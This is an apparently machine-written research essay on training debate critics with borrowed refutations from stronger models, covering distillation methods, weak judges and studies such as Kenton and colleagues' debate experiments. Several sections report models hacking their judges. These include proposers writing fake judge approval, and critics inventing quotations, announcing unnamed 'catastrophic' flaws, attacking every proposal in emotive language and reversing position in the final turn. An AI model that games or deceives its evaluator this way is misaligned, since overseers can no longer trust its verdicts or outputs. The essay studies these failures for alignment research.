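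For the critic above, the source would replace "which is prime" with "which is 41 · 41". Most failed critiques of the prime claim contain less that the source can reuse. A critique that tries n = 10 and gets 151 contains no error, because 151 is prime, so a verifier of single steps would keep it even though it doesn't help refute the claim. If a critique wrongly claims in its first line that 7 divides 71, there is nothing to keep, and the source would have to write the whole critique. A debate trainer would also need a model that can check steps in arguments, but Ren and colleagues used one built for mathematics.

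### Reusing earlier experience

A learner's own past successes are close to it in style and contain only steps that it could once take. *ExGRPO* replays them directly. In debate, the replay must include the old proposal, because a saved critique makes sense only as a reply to it. This would let the critic practise refuting claims that the proposer no longer makes, which it might otherwise forget how to do, but it would not help with the proposer's new claims.

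*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning*, or EAPO, reuses a trained model instead of that model's old texts. The model is a copy of the learner's own base model, trained in an earlier run, and it replaces some of the learner's tokens. Whenever the learner picks a token to which it gives more than about 1.65 times the probability that the trained copy does, the program discards the token and draws another from the copy. The learner then continues from the new token. The ratio for the finished response divides the learner's probability by a mixture of the two models' probabilities, weighted by how many tokens came from each.

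The program replaced fewer than 4% of the tokens, yet more than 70% of the assisted responses were correct. On three competition benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 43.3% with EAPO, 42.1% with replayed solutions from the trained copy and 40.6% with DAPO, the method used to train the copy. The EAPO learner thus outperformed the copy that advised it, but it also benefited from an entire earlier training run, and it isn't clear how DAPO would have done with the same total computation.

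In debate, the adviser would be a critic trained in an earlier run. If the new critic were about to write "n = 10", giving that number a probability of 0.3, and the adviser gave it only 0.1, the program would draw a number from the adviser instead. The adviser reads the current proposal, so its corrections don't become outdated as stored refutations do. But if the earlier run never found n = 40, the adviser probably can't supply it either.

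### Scoring the critic's own text

On-policy distillation goes furthest towards DAgger, because the learner writes everything and the source only assigns probabilities to it. Conventional distillation trains the learner on text it would rarely produce, as *Miles v0.1* (2026) puts the contrast in its description of a system for training language models. *Condition-Contrastive Extrapolation for On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) gives the advantage of each token as

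Aₜ = log q(yₜ | sₜ) − log p(yₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the prompt and the learner's text so far, q is the source's probability for the token yₜ that the learner wrote, and p is the learner's own probability for that token when it wrote it. If the learner writes "10" with a probability of 0.3 and the source gives that token a probability of 0.01, the advantage is −3.4. Each token gets its own advantage, whereas GRPO applies one verdict to the whole critique. The trainer can add the verdict as a second reward, and probably should in debate, since a critique can be unsound even when the source assigns it a high probability.

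The method needs the source's token probabilities but not its private reasoning, and it works at any point in the debate. When the proposer repeats its claim that 1681 is prime, the source can score the critic's answer, so the critic practices defending its refutation.

What it does badly is introduce an argument that the critic never writes. On average, the update reduces the reverse KL divergence

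Σ p · log(p / q)

which measures how far the learner's predictions are from the source's, weighted by how often the learner makes them. According to *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026), this penalises text that the source finds unlikely but puts little direct pressure on the learner to try what it has left unexplored. Take the earlier choice between a refutation and a quibble, with the learner giving the refutation a probability of 0.0001 and the source giving it 0.5. The average push on the refutation's logit is about 0.0009, nine times the push from the reward. Training on the source's own text would give a push of about 0.5.

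*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Where the source spreads its probability over several tokens, the method adds a term that pulls the learner towards all of them, as training on the source's text would. Across six mathematics benchmarks, this raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points for models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The term could therefore help when the source gives "40" half the probability, provided the critic has already written "n =".

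A strong source can fail even when the learner writes all the text. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 base model with two sources of similar ability. The learner improved more with the source that had been trained from a base model using GRPO. That source's likely next tokens also overlapped more with the learner's from the start. In a second comparison, a source trained on the same data as the learner gave only limited gains, although it was larger and scored higher. A version of that source with further reinforcement learning gave much larger gains.

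Li and colleagues' third experiment is the most worrying for debate trainers. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled into it the version from before that training. The model lost all its gains. Using a seven-billion-parameter source from the same family, which scored slightly higher than the learner, caused the same loss. If a critic has learned to refute through debate, distillation from a stronger general-purpose model could undo that learning, because the source's probabilities reflect its habits, whether or not those habits are better. In other failing cases, Li and colleagues restored progress by first fine-tuning the learner on the source's text. They also found that the source's scores became less reliable later in long texts, which would matter for a critic's final turns.

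### How the methods compare

The percentages above come from different models and benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The table compares the methods by what the source can add and how much the resulting text differs from the learner's own.

| Method | New content it can introduce | Text that trains the learner | Distance from the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole borrowed refutation | Anything the source can write | The source's text | Large |
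| SCOPE | Everything after the first faulty step | The learner's correct steps and the source's ending | Moderate, but large if the error comes early |
| Prefix-RFT | The opening of an argument | Some of the source's opening and the learner's ending | Moderate |
| BREAD | The opening, as a prompt only | The learner's ending | Small, though it starts from an unfamiliar position |
| Guide | An idea that fits in a hint | The learner's text, written with the hint | Small |
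| EAPO | Choices that an earlier trained copy prefers | The learner's text with a few tokens replaced | Small |
| On-policy distillation | Preferences among tokens the learner already tries | The learner's text | None |

Help that gives the critic more new content is usually also further from what the critic would write itself, but hints and openings are exceptions. The hint "Make every term a multiple of 41" contains nearly the whole idea of the refutation, yet the critic can still write every word of the critique itself. For a claim that the critic almost never refutes, a trainer might therefore try a hint first, then an opening, and a complete refutation only if both fail. Distillation and replay make more sense later, when the critic sometimes finds the argument and needs to find it reliably.

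The best choice also depends on the type of mismatch. If the critic understands the source's arguments but copies their style, a hint keeps the source's wording out of the training text. If the critic can't follow the arguments, it needs smaller steps, and a stronger source may make the problem worse. To practice answering challenges, the critic must be trained on its later turns, which none of the single-answer experiments in mathematics included. Refutations don't go stale if the source reads the current proposal, but this requires a new call to the source each time.

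Guide and BREAD both set the amount of help based on whether the learner's attempts succeeded, which is easy to determine when a program can check the answer. In debate, the judge decides whether an attempt succeeded. If a misleading critique wins even one of the eight debates, the program treats the claim as one the critic can handle and withholds the help.

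## How a weak judge rewards a borrowed refutation

Methods for training models on mathematics, such as LUFFY, borrow only solutions whose final answers match the known ones, so a borrowed solution always earns the full reward. The reward for a borrowed refutation depends instead on the debate judge. A weak judge may reject a sound refutation or accept a false critique, and training then reinforces the wrong text. A critic can also learn judge hacking, which means winning verdicts by causing and exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

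### Two wrong verdicts

Suppose the proposer claims that n² + n + 41 is always prime, and the trainer places the n = 40 refutation beside seven of the critic's own critiques. The judge loses track of the factorisation and rejects the refutation, but it accepts two of the critic's own critiques that are bluffs. One invents a quotation from the proposal, and the other announces a fatal flaw without naming it. Each bluff gets an advantage of +3/4, while the refutation gets −1/4, the same as the five critiques that failed. The update therefore makes the only sound argument in the group less likely.

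A wrong verdict does the most damage to a refutation that the critic has half learned. In the earlier toy example, the push on an argument's logit is p(1 − p) times its advantage, where p is the argument's probability. At p = 0.0001 the push on the refutation is almost zero, while at p = ½ it is about −0.06, the largest it can be with this advantage. The bluffs gain in either case. Without the borrowed text, two winners among seven would each get an advantage of +5/7, or 0.71, so adding a sound refutation that loses makes the bluffs' advantage slightly larger.

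Averaging several votes weakens the effect. If the refutation wins three votes out of eight, each bluff wins six and the other critiques win none, the refutation gets +0.14 and each bluff gets +0.52. Training then favours the refutation, but less than it favours the bluffs.

Over many groups, the outcome depends on two rates. Let s be the probability that the judge accepts the sound refutation, and b the probability that it accepts an unsound critique. If all seven of the critic's own attempts are unsound, the refutation's average advantage is

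7(s − b)/8

so training favours it on average whenever s is greater than b. With s = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the average is +0.18, but the refutation still gets a negative advantage in 46% of groups. A trainer can estimate both rates before training by showing the judge sound refutations and bluffs about proposals whose answers are known.

A weak judge can also accept a false critique from a stronger model. Suppose the proposer makes the narrower, true claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for n from 0 to 39. The stronger model replies that n = 39 gives 1601, which is divisible by 23. It isn't, since 23 × 69 = 1587 and 23 × 70 = 1610, but the judge doesn't do the division. If the critic's own seven attempts lose, the false critique gets an advantage of +7/8, the same as the n = 40 refutation gets with a perfect judge. The critic then learns to assert divisors it hasn't checked.

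False critiques become a bigger problem as the proposer improves, because correct proposals have no sound refutation. Suppose the source writes a sound refutation of every false proposal and a false critique of every correct one, and the judge accepts 80% of the sound refutations and 20% of the false critiques. When half the proposals are correct, 20% of the borrowed critiques that win are false. That share rises to 43% when 75% of the proposals are correct, and to 69% when 90% are.

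### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues provide the fullest evidence on how a critic behaves before a weak judge. They used problems resembling those of the AIME, half for training and half for validation. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about 67% of the validation problems on its own. The debaters' model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The main debates had two turns, a proposal and a critique, and the judge decided only whether the proposal's final answer was correct. This rule limits the reward for a refutation, because a critic that finds a real gap in the reasoning should still lose if the answer is right.

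| Source of the proposer's reward | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the proposal alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the proposal and a critique | 74.7% |
| A program compares the answer with the known one | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between an unaided judge and verified rewards. The figures pool three runs without a critic and four debate runs with different word limits or prompts, but the verified-reward figure comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this is too confident because it treats several answers to one question as independent.

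They consider the stability of the judge more important than the two-point gain. They measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1. If 75% of answers are right, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 75% but, by convention, an MCC of 0. Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training, while the proposer's reward rose and its accuracy eventually declined. With a critic, the MCC held up for much longer.

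The proposers that were trained alone learned to write comments as if they were the judge or the critic. About 90% of answers contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. In one example, the proposer had to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters left after lunch. It wrongly assumed that the last letter always arrived before any more typing, so it answered 128 instead of 704. Its answer included made-up approval from the judge, and the real judge retraced the argument and accepted it.

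The critic stopped most of this, and some of its critiques were good refutations. Late in one run, a proposer claimed that the minimum of an expression in three positive numbers was (11√105 − 81)/2, about 15.86. The critic replied in fewer than 100 words that the expression could reach this value only if a certain cubic had three positive roots, but it has only one real root. The objection is sound, since the true minimum is 22√11 − 57, about 15.97. The judge ruled against the proposer.

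But the critic also hacked the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and won on almost every question, apparently because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues report in their post that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in those runs. They then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that rose the further a critique went over, and left the private reasoning unlimited. The limits kept the game balanced, but the critic still used bold type and capitals, and demanded that the judge reject answers for a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". At 150 words it grew more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

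A borrowed refutation would have to meet the same length limit. The n = 40 refutation fits in one sentence, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. A source model that writes a page would be penalized even if its argument were sound.

Bluffing was worst with a deliberately weakened judge, which could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. In two-turn debates, the critic relied mainly on bluffs. It made up quotations from the proposal or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and these bluffs easily swayed the judge. Adding a rebuttal helped the judge and brought the proposer's accuracy close to its level in two-turn debates with the normal judge. Letting the proposer expose bluffs might therefore give a sound borrowed refutation a fairer chance against them, provided that the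 proposer doesn't also persuade the judge to reject it.

Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that persuasive habits generalize to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the gap between training and validation rewards widened much more when rewards were based on verified answers than when they came from the judge. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a critic that copies a stronger model's winning critiques might learn their persuasive tone faster than their mathematics.

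One way to try to prevent hacking is to reward the critic only when the judge reaches the correct verdict. The critic then has to support right answers as well as refute wrong ones. In Kenton and colleagues' test of this reward, described earlier, the critic improved only slowly. Inserting refutations known to be sound would help identify the cause. If the judge accepts them, the critic probably lacks good arguments. If the judge rejects them, borrowing more would not help until the judge improves.

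### A critic that always attacks

Wells and colleagues saw stronger hacking in a similar experiment, in which Qwen3-30B-A3B debated harder problems from the MATH benchmark with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In the four-turn version, the critic learned to condemn every proposal in emotive language. Sometimes it agreed with the proposal in its first turn and then attacked it in the debate's final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the judge's agreement with the truth dropped sharply, mostly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, showed the same trend more slowly.

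The proposer's accuracy still rose. The proposer learns from differences in reward, and some of these can remain even when the judge is harsh. If correct proposals win 20% of the time and wrong ones 5%, correct ones still have the higher average advantage. But the critic's update directly rewards the empty attacks. If a borrowed refutation were grouped with seven such attacks, the baseline b would be high, and the refutation could easily end up with a negative advantage.

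The plots show one random seed, and Kenton and colleagues point out that the untrained debater had already nearly mastered the problems. They suspect this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. A critic that sees few wrong proposals has little to gain from finding real errors.

### Borrowed opponents and borrowed training text

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues used unnamed models, called through an API, as frozen critics. These critics did no better than having no critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer.

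But those critics served only as opponents. Their critiques affected the proposer's reward, but the runs didn't train any model to write critiques, so they don't show whether a critic would learn from a refutation placed among its own responses.

The runs with frozen critics may still bear on the question indirectly. If the critics failed because the judge disbelieved their sound objections, the same judge would also give borrowed refutations low rewards. If the critics failed because the proposer learned which errors they missed, a critic that keeps learning could avoid the problem. Kenton and colleagues describe the runs too briefly to tell which happened.

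### Selecting the critique that the judge likes best

A trainer might sample many critiques from a source and borrow the one that most persuades the judge. Gould and colleagues, at the research group Arcadia Alignment, measured the effect of this selection. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 proposals and 50 critiques of each. After reading each critique, a weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the proposal was correct. Across 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one barely changed the proposer's accuracy.

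The average hides differences between questions. Selection helped on five of the ten programming questions, where the stronger critiques included a numerical counterexample that weaker ones lacked. On one of these questions, the proposer used the formula N · M · (N · M + N − 1) for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit a whole tree. A weak critique contained a miscalculation for N = 2 and M = 1 and wrongly confirmed the formula's answer of 6. The judge gave the proposal a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique gave the true value for the same case, 4, and the judge lowered the chance to zero.

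The stronger critique's number is wrong too. The tree is a centre with two leaves. The walk takes one step to the first leaf, one step back and an average of three more to reach the other leaf, so the correct average is 5. The critique is right that the formula fails for this tree, but the judge gave it full reward without catching the wrong number. A trainer who borrowed this critique would teach the critic a false calculation along with a real counterexample.

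On a harder programming question, even the critique the judge preferred most contained no working counterexample. It went through cases that the program handled correctly, followed by a claim that some other case would fail. Selecting critiques by the judge's preference lowered the proposer's accuracy on that question, so this method seems safe for borrowed critiques only where the model that wrote them can find the error.

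In a follow-up comment on the Arcadia Alignment post, one participant distinguishes averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques from picking the harshest one. Averaging improved the results considerably, while picking the harshest critique added little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal. A trainer using outside critiques might do better to score the proposer by averaging over them than by searching for the most persuasive one. All these results come from selecting among samples, with the debaters' private reasoning turned off, and with further training debaters may learn tricks that no sample contained.

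### When the judge checks the critic

Elasky and colleagues, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate needs a critic with better judgement than the judge, and a judge that treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. They reviewed transcripts to see whether the judge worked through the problem for itself before reaching a correct verdict. In the three model pairings where debate helped, the judge did so in at least 91% of the debates reviewed. In one of the other pairings, gpt-oss-20B judging gpt-oss-120B, the rate fell from 67–82% when only the proposer spoke to 16–31% when a critic spoke too. The judge had started to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it.

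Where debate helped, the judge accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. This is encouraging for borrowed refutations, but these critics were free to agree with the proposer, and they mostly erred by approving wrong answers. A critic rewarded only when the judge rejects an answer has a reason to invent objections, so training should produce more false critiques. A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge* made a related objection, that a critic who may agree is more like an assistant to the judge than an opponent.

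Even a judge that checks tends to follow the critic. In the same post, Qwen3.5-35B judged debates by Qwen3.5-122B. Its recall, roughly the share of cases it labels correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of this is "rubber stamping". The questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder, so some of the drop would occur without any deference. Deference makes the judge more likely to accept a borrowed refutation, whether it is sound (which raises s) or false (which raises b).

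The mathematics results in the post show that a critic can also appear to help when it only undoes the harm from the proposer's extra arguments. With gpt-oss, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.682 after the proposer argued alone and 0.746 after a debate, but 0.750 when the judge read only the solution. With the larger Qwen pairing, debate scored 0.690, higher than both the proposer arguing alone (0.535) and the solution by itself (0.641). Before borrowing critiques, a trainer should therefore compare the judge's verdicts after a debate with its verdicts from the solution alone.

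### Judges and text from stronger models

Borrowed refutations usually come from a model stronger than the learner, and strong models' mistakes are harder to notice. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 models as verifiers of solutions written by 15 models. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The weaker writers made visible errors, such as contradicting themselves, while the stronger ones carried an early mistake consistently through to the end. Verifiers accepted most correct solutions from any writer, and slightly more from the strong ones.

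If critiques behave like solutions, which would need to be tested, a mixed group favors the borrowed critique. When the proposal is true, all eight critiques are false. At the acceptance rates those figures imply, the borrowed critique wins 83% of the time and each of the critic's own seven wins 32% of the time, so the borrowed critique's average advantage is 7(0.83 − 0.32)/8, or about +0.45. The critic would learn to imitate the source's errors because they are better written than its own.

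Training the judge on text from the current source model may reduce the problem. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. Across three judge models and three training methods, judges trained on weaker models' solutions did 0.9 to 6.2 points worse on stronger models' solutions. Retraining on the stronger models' solutions improved accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Debate experiments usually keep the judge fixed, but a trainer who changes the source model partway through might need to retrain the judge at the same time.

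*Hard2Verify* (2025) suggests that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the best solvers. When three strong models checked their own solutions to difficult problems step by step, they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so the result shows only that the models rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones. They could still have missed many of the errors that matter most in debate.

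### Filtering borrowed refutations

A trainer can check a borrowed refutation before or after the judge sees it, but filtering only the borrowed text leaves much of the problem unsolved. In the earlier group, the judge rejects the n = 40 refutation and accepts two bluffs. The table shows the advantages that would result from different uses of a perfect filter that confirms the refutation.

| Use of the filter | Refutation | Each bluff | Each other critique |
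|---|---|---|---|
| None: the judge's verdict stands | −1/4 | +3/4 | −1/4 |
| Drop the refutation because the judge was wrong | (none) | +5/7 | −2/7 |
| Give the refutation a reward of 1 | +5/8 | +5/8 | −3/8 |
| Check all eight critiques and ignore the judge | +7/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 |

Only the last option discourages the bluffs, and it requires checking every critique the critic writes. Overriding the judge only for the borrowed text also rewards the critic inconsistently, since the same refutation loses when the critic writes it unaided.

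When the trainer knows the right answer, it can remove every attack on a correct proposal. Kenton and colleagues kept the answers out of their main training because debate is meant for questions without known answers, and where answers are known, the trainer can reward the proposer directly. Known answers could still help train a critic on solved problems, in the hope that its skill carries over to unsolved ones. But a known answer confirms only that the proposal is wrong, so the critique that gave 4 for the random walk would pass this filter. *MADA-RL* avoids the judge by rewarding the critic when its own final answer is correct, but the critic can give a correct answer without refuting the wrong one.

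A second, stronger model can reread the borrowed critiques more carefully than the training judge does. This takes little compute because each group has only one borrowed critique. In the earlier example with 75% correct proposals, if a filter passed 90% of the sound refutations and 5% of the false critiques, 14% of the critiques that passed would be false, compared with 43% under the weak judge alone. The gain shrinks if the source and the filter come from the same model family and therefore accept the same mistakes.

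*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) combines a verifier that takes little compute with a more reliable one. The method uses the first verifier's confidence score to decide when to call the reliable one, and it has to do so more often when the scores of right and wrong answers overlap more. In debate, however, the dangerous critiques are the ones a weak judge accepts with confidence, so a trainer should also send a random sample of confident verdicts to the stronger judge. The paper's reliable checks compared answers or Sudoku moves with known solutions, which a debate trainer may not have.

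**Formal checks.** A program can test the evidence in some refutations. For the prime claim, the source could supply n = 40 and the factors 41 and 41 in a fixed format, and a program could confirm that 40² + 40 + 41 = 41 × 41. The check would also have to confirm that the proposal covers n = 40. If the proposer has narrowed its claim to n from 0 to 39, the arithmetic is still right but the refutation is irrelevant. Deciding what a proposal claims usually takes a model or a person, so the check is only partly formal.

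For code, a program can run the proposed solution on the critic's input, but it needs the correct output for comparison. In the random-walk example, a slow and reliable calculation would return 5, showing that both the formula's 6 and the critique's 4 are wrong. Such filters work best for counterexamples. They would reject a sound objection that a step doesn't follow, because it includes nothing to run, and a critic trained on what remains might stop making such objections.

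A trainer who tests a filter only on false claims will not notice if it also passes attacks on true ones. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) gives two conditions for a verifier that can also be applied to the filter. Completeness means that the verifier accepts correct solutions, and soundness means that no wrong solution can trick it, however cleverly written. For refutations, completeness requires the filter to pass real refutations of false claims, and soundness requires it to reject every attack on a true claim. A trainer can test soundness by having the strongest available source attack claims known to be true and counting how many attacks the filter passes.

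Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic need not be fair. They compare it to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of guilt, and accept that it may lie because they discard it after training. This is reasonable if the proposer is the only concern, but teaching the critic to attack every claim defeats the purpose if the trainer wants a critic that refutes.

Borrowing concessions from a stronger model wouldn't fix this under the usual rewards. Suppose the proposal is true, the borrowed reply is a concession that the proposal contains no error, and one of the critic's seven attacks wins by bluffing. The concession gets −1/8 and the bluff gets +7/8. Kenton and colleagues saw the same pressure when they told their critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct answers. It attacked and quibbled as much as a critic told to attack.

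In the discussion under *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky and colleagues propose different rewards, though they had not yet trained debaters with them. When the debaters disagree, one wins and the other loses. When they agree, both score 0 if they are right and both lose if they are wrong. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, conceding a true claim is better than attacking it whenever the judge accepts false attacks less than half the time. However, the penalty for agreeing on a wrong answer can only be applied when the right answer is known. When it isn't, a critic that almost never finds n = 40 would do better to concede the claim about primes than to keep looking for a refutation.

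## Whether the critic learns to refute or only to imitate

Even with sound refutations and a judge that makes no mistakes, a critic could win more debates without getting better at refuting. It could memorise the source's refutations and repeat them against any claim that looks similar. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime fails at n = 40. A critic that has learned why can refute similar claims, because n² + n + c equals c² whenever n = c − 1. For c = 17, this gives n = 16 and 289 = 17 × 17. A critic that only repeats n = 40 gets 1657, which is prime, so its objection fails.

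### What counts as learning to refute

A critic can also learn something between a single number and a general skill. The table shows how three habits would work on three false claims.

| Claim: always prime | Repeat n = 40 | Use n = c − 1 | Use n = c, so that c divides every term |
|---|---|---|---|
| n² + n + 41 | 1681 = 41 × 41 | 1681 = 41 × 41 | 1763 = 41 × 43 |
| n² + n + 17 | 1657, a prime | 289 = 17 × 17 | 323 = 17 × 19 |
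| 2n² + 29 | 3229, a prime | 1597, a prime | 1711 = 29 × 59 |

A critic that repeats 40 has learned an answer rather than a method. Setting n = c − 1, where c is the constant term, is a real method, but it works reliably only for polynomials that begin with n² + n. Choosing n so that every term is a multiple of c works on all three claims. Before using a new claim as a test, testers have to check that the copied answer doesn't refute it too, because 40 also happens to refute the claim about n² + n + 11 (1651 = 13 × 127).

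A good critic also has to know when not to object. The claim that n² + n + 41 is always odd for integer n is true, because n² + n = n(n + 1) is even. A critic that only imitates refutations might still object that n = 40 gives 41 × 41, which shows only that the expression isn't always prime.

A critic has learned to refute to the extent that it finds sound objections to false claims not answered by the refutations it was trained on, and doesn't object to true ones. This definition is behavioural, so it doesn't require a theory of what happens inside the model.

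### Six tests

The simplest test uses new claims with the same flaw, such as c = 17 after training on c = 41. A harder test uses new kinds of flaw. For example, a proposer might claim that if 6 divides a product, it must divide one of the factors, which fails for 4 × 9. A critic trained only on polynomials could miss this even if it had learned a method for refuting claims about polynomials, so testers should report the two scores separately.

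The test must include true claims, because a critic that attacks everything could do well on false ones. Kenton and colleagues' critic often attacked right answers with bluffs. Each false claim should therefore have a true counterpart with similar wording, such as the claim that n² + n + 17 is prime for n from 0 to 15. A critic that attacks 90% of false claims and 85% of true ones is much worse at telling them apart than one that attacks 60% of false claims and 5% of true ones.

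Testers can check whether the critic can defend an objection by scripting the proposer's reply, for example by having the proposer insist that 289 is prime. Some scripted rebuttals should be right, to see whether the critic withdraws a bad objection. A refusal to withdraw is harder to interpret, because ordinary debate rewards give the critic no reason to concede.

Paraphrasing a critique separates its argument from its style. Another model rewrites each critique in plain prose, keeping the numbers and reasoning steps, and the judge rules on both versions. If the critic wins 80% of debates with its own wording and 50% with the plain version, its style probably accounts for the difference. Testers should also check that the paraphraser doesn't repair unsound critiques.

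The last test compares the critic's pass@k before and after training. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A critic that refutes a claim once in 10,000 critiques has a 2.5% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts and a 19% chance in 2,048. Training that only makes refutations the critic can already produce more frequent raises pass@1 but hardly changes pass@k for very large k, while training that adds new refutations should raise both.

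A weak judge can't score this test. If it accepts 5% of unsound critiques, it will almost certainly accept at least one out of 256. The tester needs a program or a much more reliable reader to check the successes.

### Copying ChatGPT's style

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT show that a model's style can improve a lot without its ability improving. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

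The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitator 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after imitation training, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. GPT-4's ratings of the answers followed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings, so using a model as the judge wouldn't necessarily have exposed the problem.

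The same work also contains evidence in favor of imitation. When Gudibande and colleagues trained on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions resembling those in Natural Questions, the larger model's score rose from 20 to 27. The work can be read as showing either that imitation transfers style and little else, or that it transfers content when the examples closely match the task, as refutations of the proposer's actual claims would. The models are now old, and recalling a fact is different from applying a method to a new polynomial, so the experiment is mainly useful as a warning about how to measure success.

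### Critics trained on critiques

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of imitation in critics. They collected about 10,000 critiques of mathematics solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, keeping those with the right verdict, and fine-tuned two 14-billion-parameter models on them. They then measured how often each critic judged a solution correctly, and how often the model that wrote the solution answered correctly after reading the critique. The table gives results on AIME 2025 in per cent.

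| Model and critic | Correct verdicts | Right answers after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, no critique | (none) | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before fine-tuning | 51.8 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after fine-tuning | 80.6 | 15.0 |
| Distilled R1 14B, no critique | (none) | 49.2 |
| Distilled R1 14B, before fine-tuning | 71.5 | 52.1 |
| Distilled R1 14B, after fine-tuning | 78.9 | 51.4 |

The critics' verdicts improved, but their critiques barely helped the model correct its answers. Tang and colleagues found that the critics often reached the right verdict through flawed reasoning and gave vague advice or restated the problem.

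The 80.6% may be less impressive than it looks. If the tested solutions were a fair sample, about 86% were wrong, so a critic that rejected every solution would have scored higher. The distilled model's verdicts are better evidence of learning, since about half of its solutions were right. For that model, a later table gives the revision score before fine-tuning as 50.0% instead of 52.1%, so it isn't clear whether fine-tuning helped or hurt slightly.

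Tang and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned critics with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. The accuracy of the Qwen model's revised answers rose to 18.5%. It reached 21.2% when the reward also included the share of revised solutions that were correct, added only if the critic had correctly rejected a wrong solution. This reward could also favour a critique that just states the answer, so higher scores after revision don't prove that the critic found the error.

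Tang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning produces superficial critics, but the cause may instead be superficial training data. They filtered the data for verdicts, format and leaked answers but did not check whether the reasoning was sound, so a critic could have faithfully copied poor arguments. Training only on other models' refutations whose evidence has been checked might give a better result.

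*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in programming, though its critic learned from its own model's text. The model wrote critiques after seeing a program's test results, and fine-tuning taught it to write them without seeing the results. Reinforcement learning then rewarded critiques that led to a working revision. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, 7.88% of the original programs worked.

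| Critic | Programs repaired | Programs broken | Working programs after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| After fine-tuning | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| After reinforcement learning | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |

If these figures are shares of all programs, as they appear to be, the fine-tuned critic's advice broke about 38% of the programs that already worked, compared with 11% after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning still improved the critic's ability to tell working programs from broken ones, raising its macro-F1 from 61.2 to 68.6, so a test of its verdicts alone would have missed the harm.

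The critic trained by Xie and colleagues also helped GPT-4o, which had not written the programs used in training, and it remained useful over several rounds of revision. This suggests it learned more than the habits of one opponent. But the reinforcement learning had access to test results, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of imitation from that of extra information.

Some researchers avoid borrowed explanations. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) trains a critic to choose between answers to questions about images, starting with about 40,000 comparisons. It discards GPT's explanations of the comparisons, partly to avoid making the critic a "passive reproducer" of GPT's judgements. This design choice doesn't show what effect keeping the explanations would have had.

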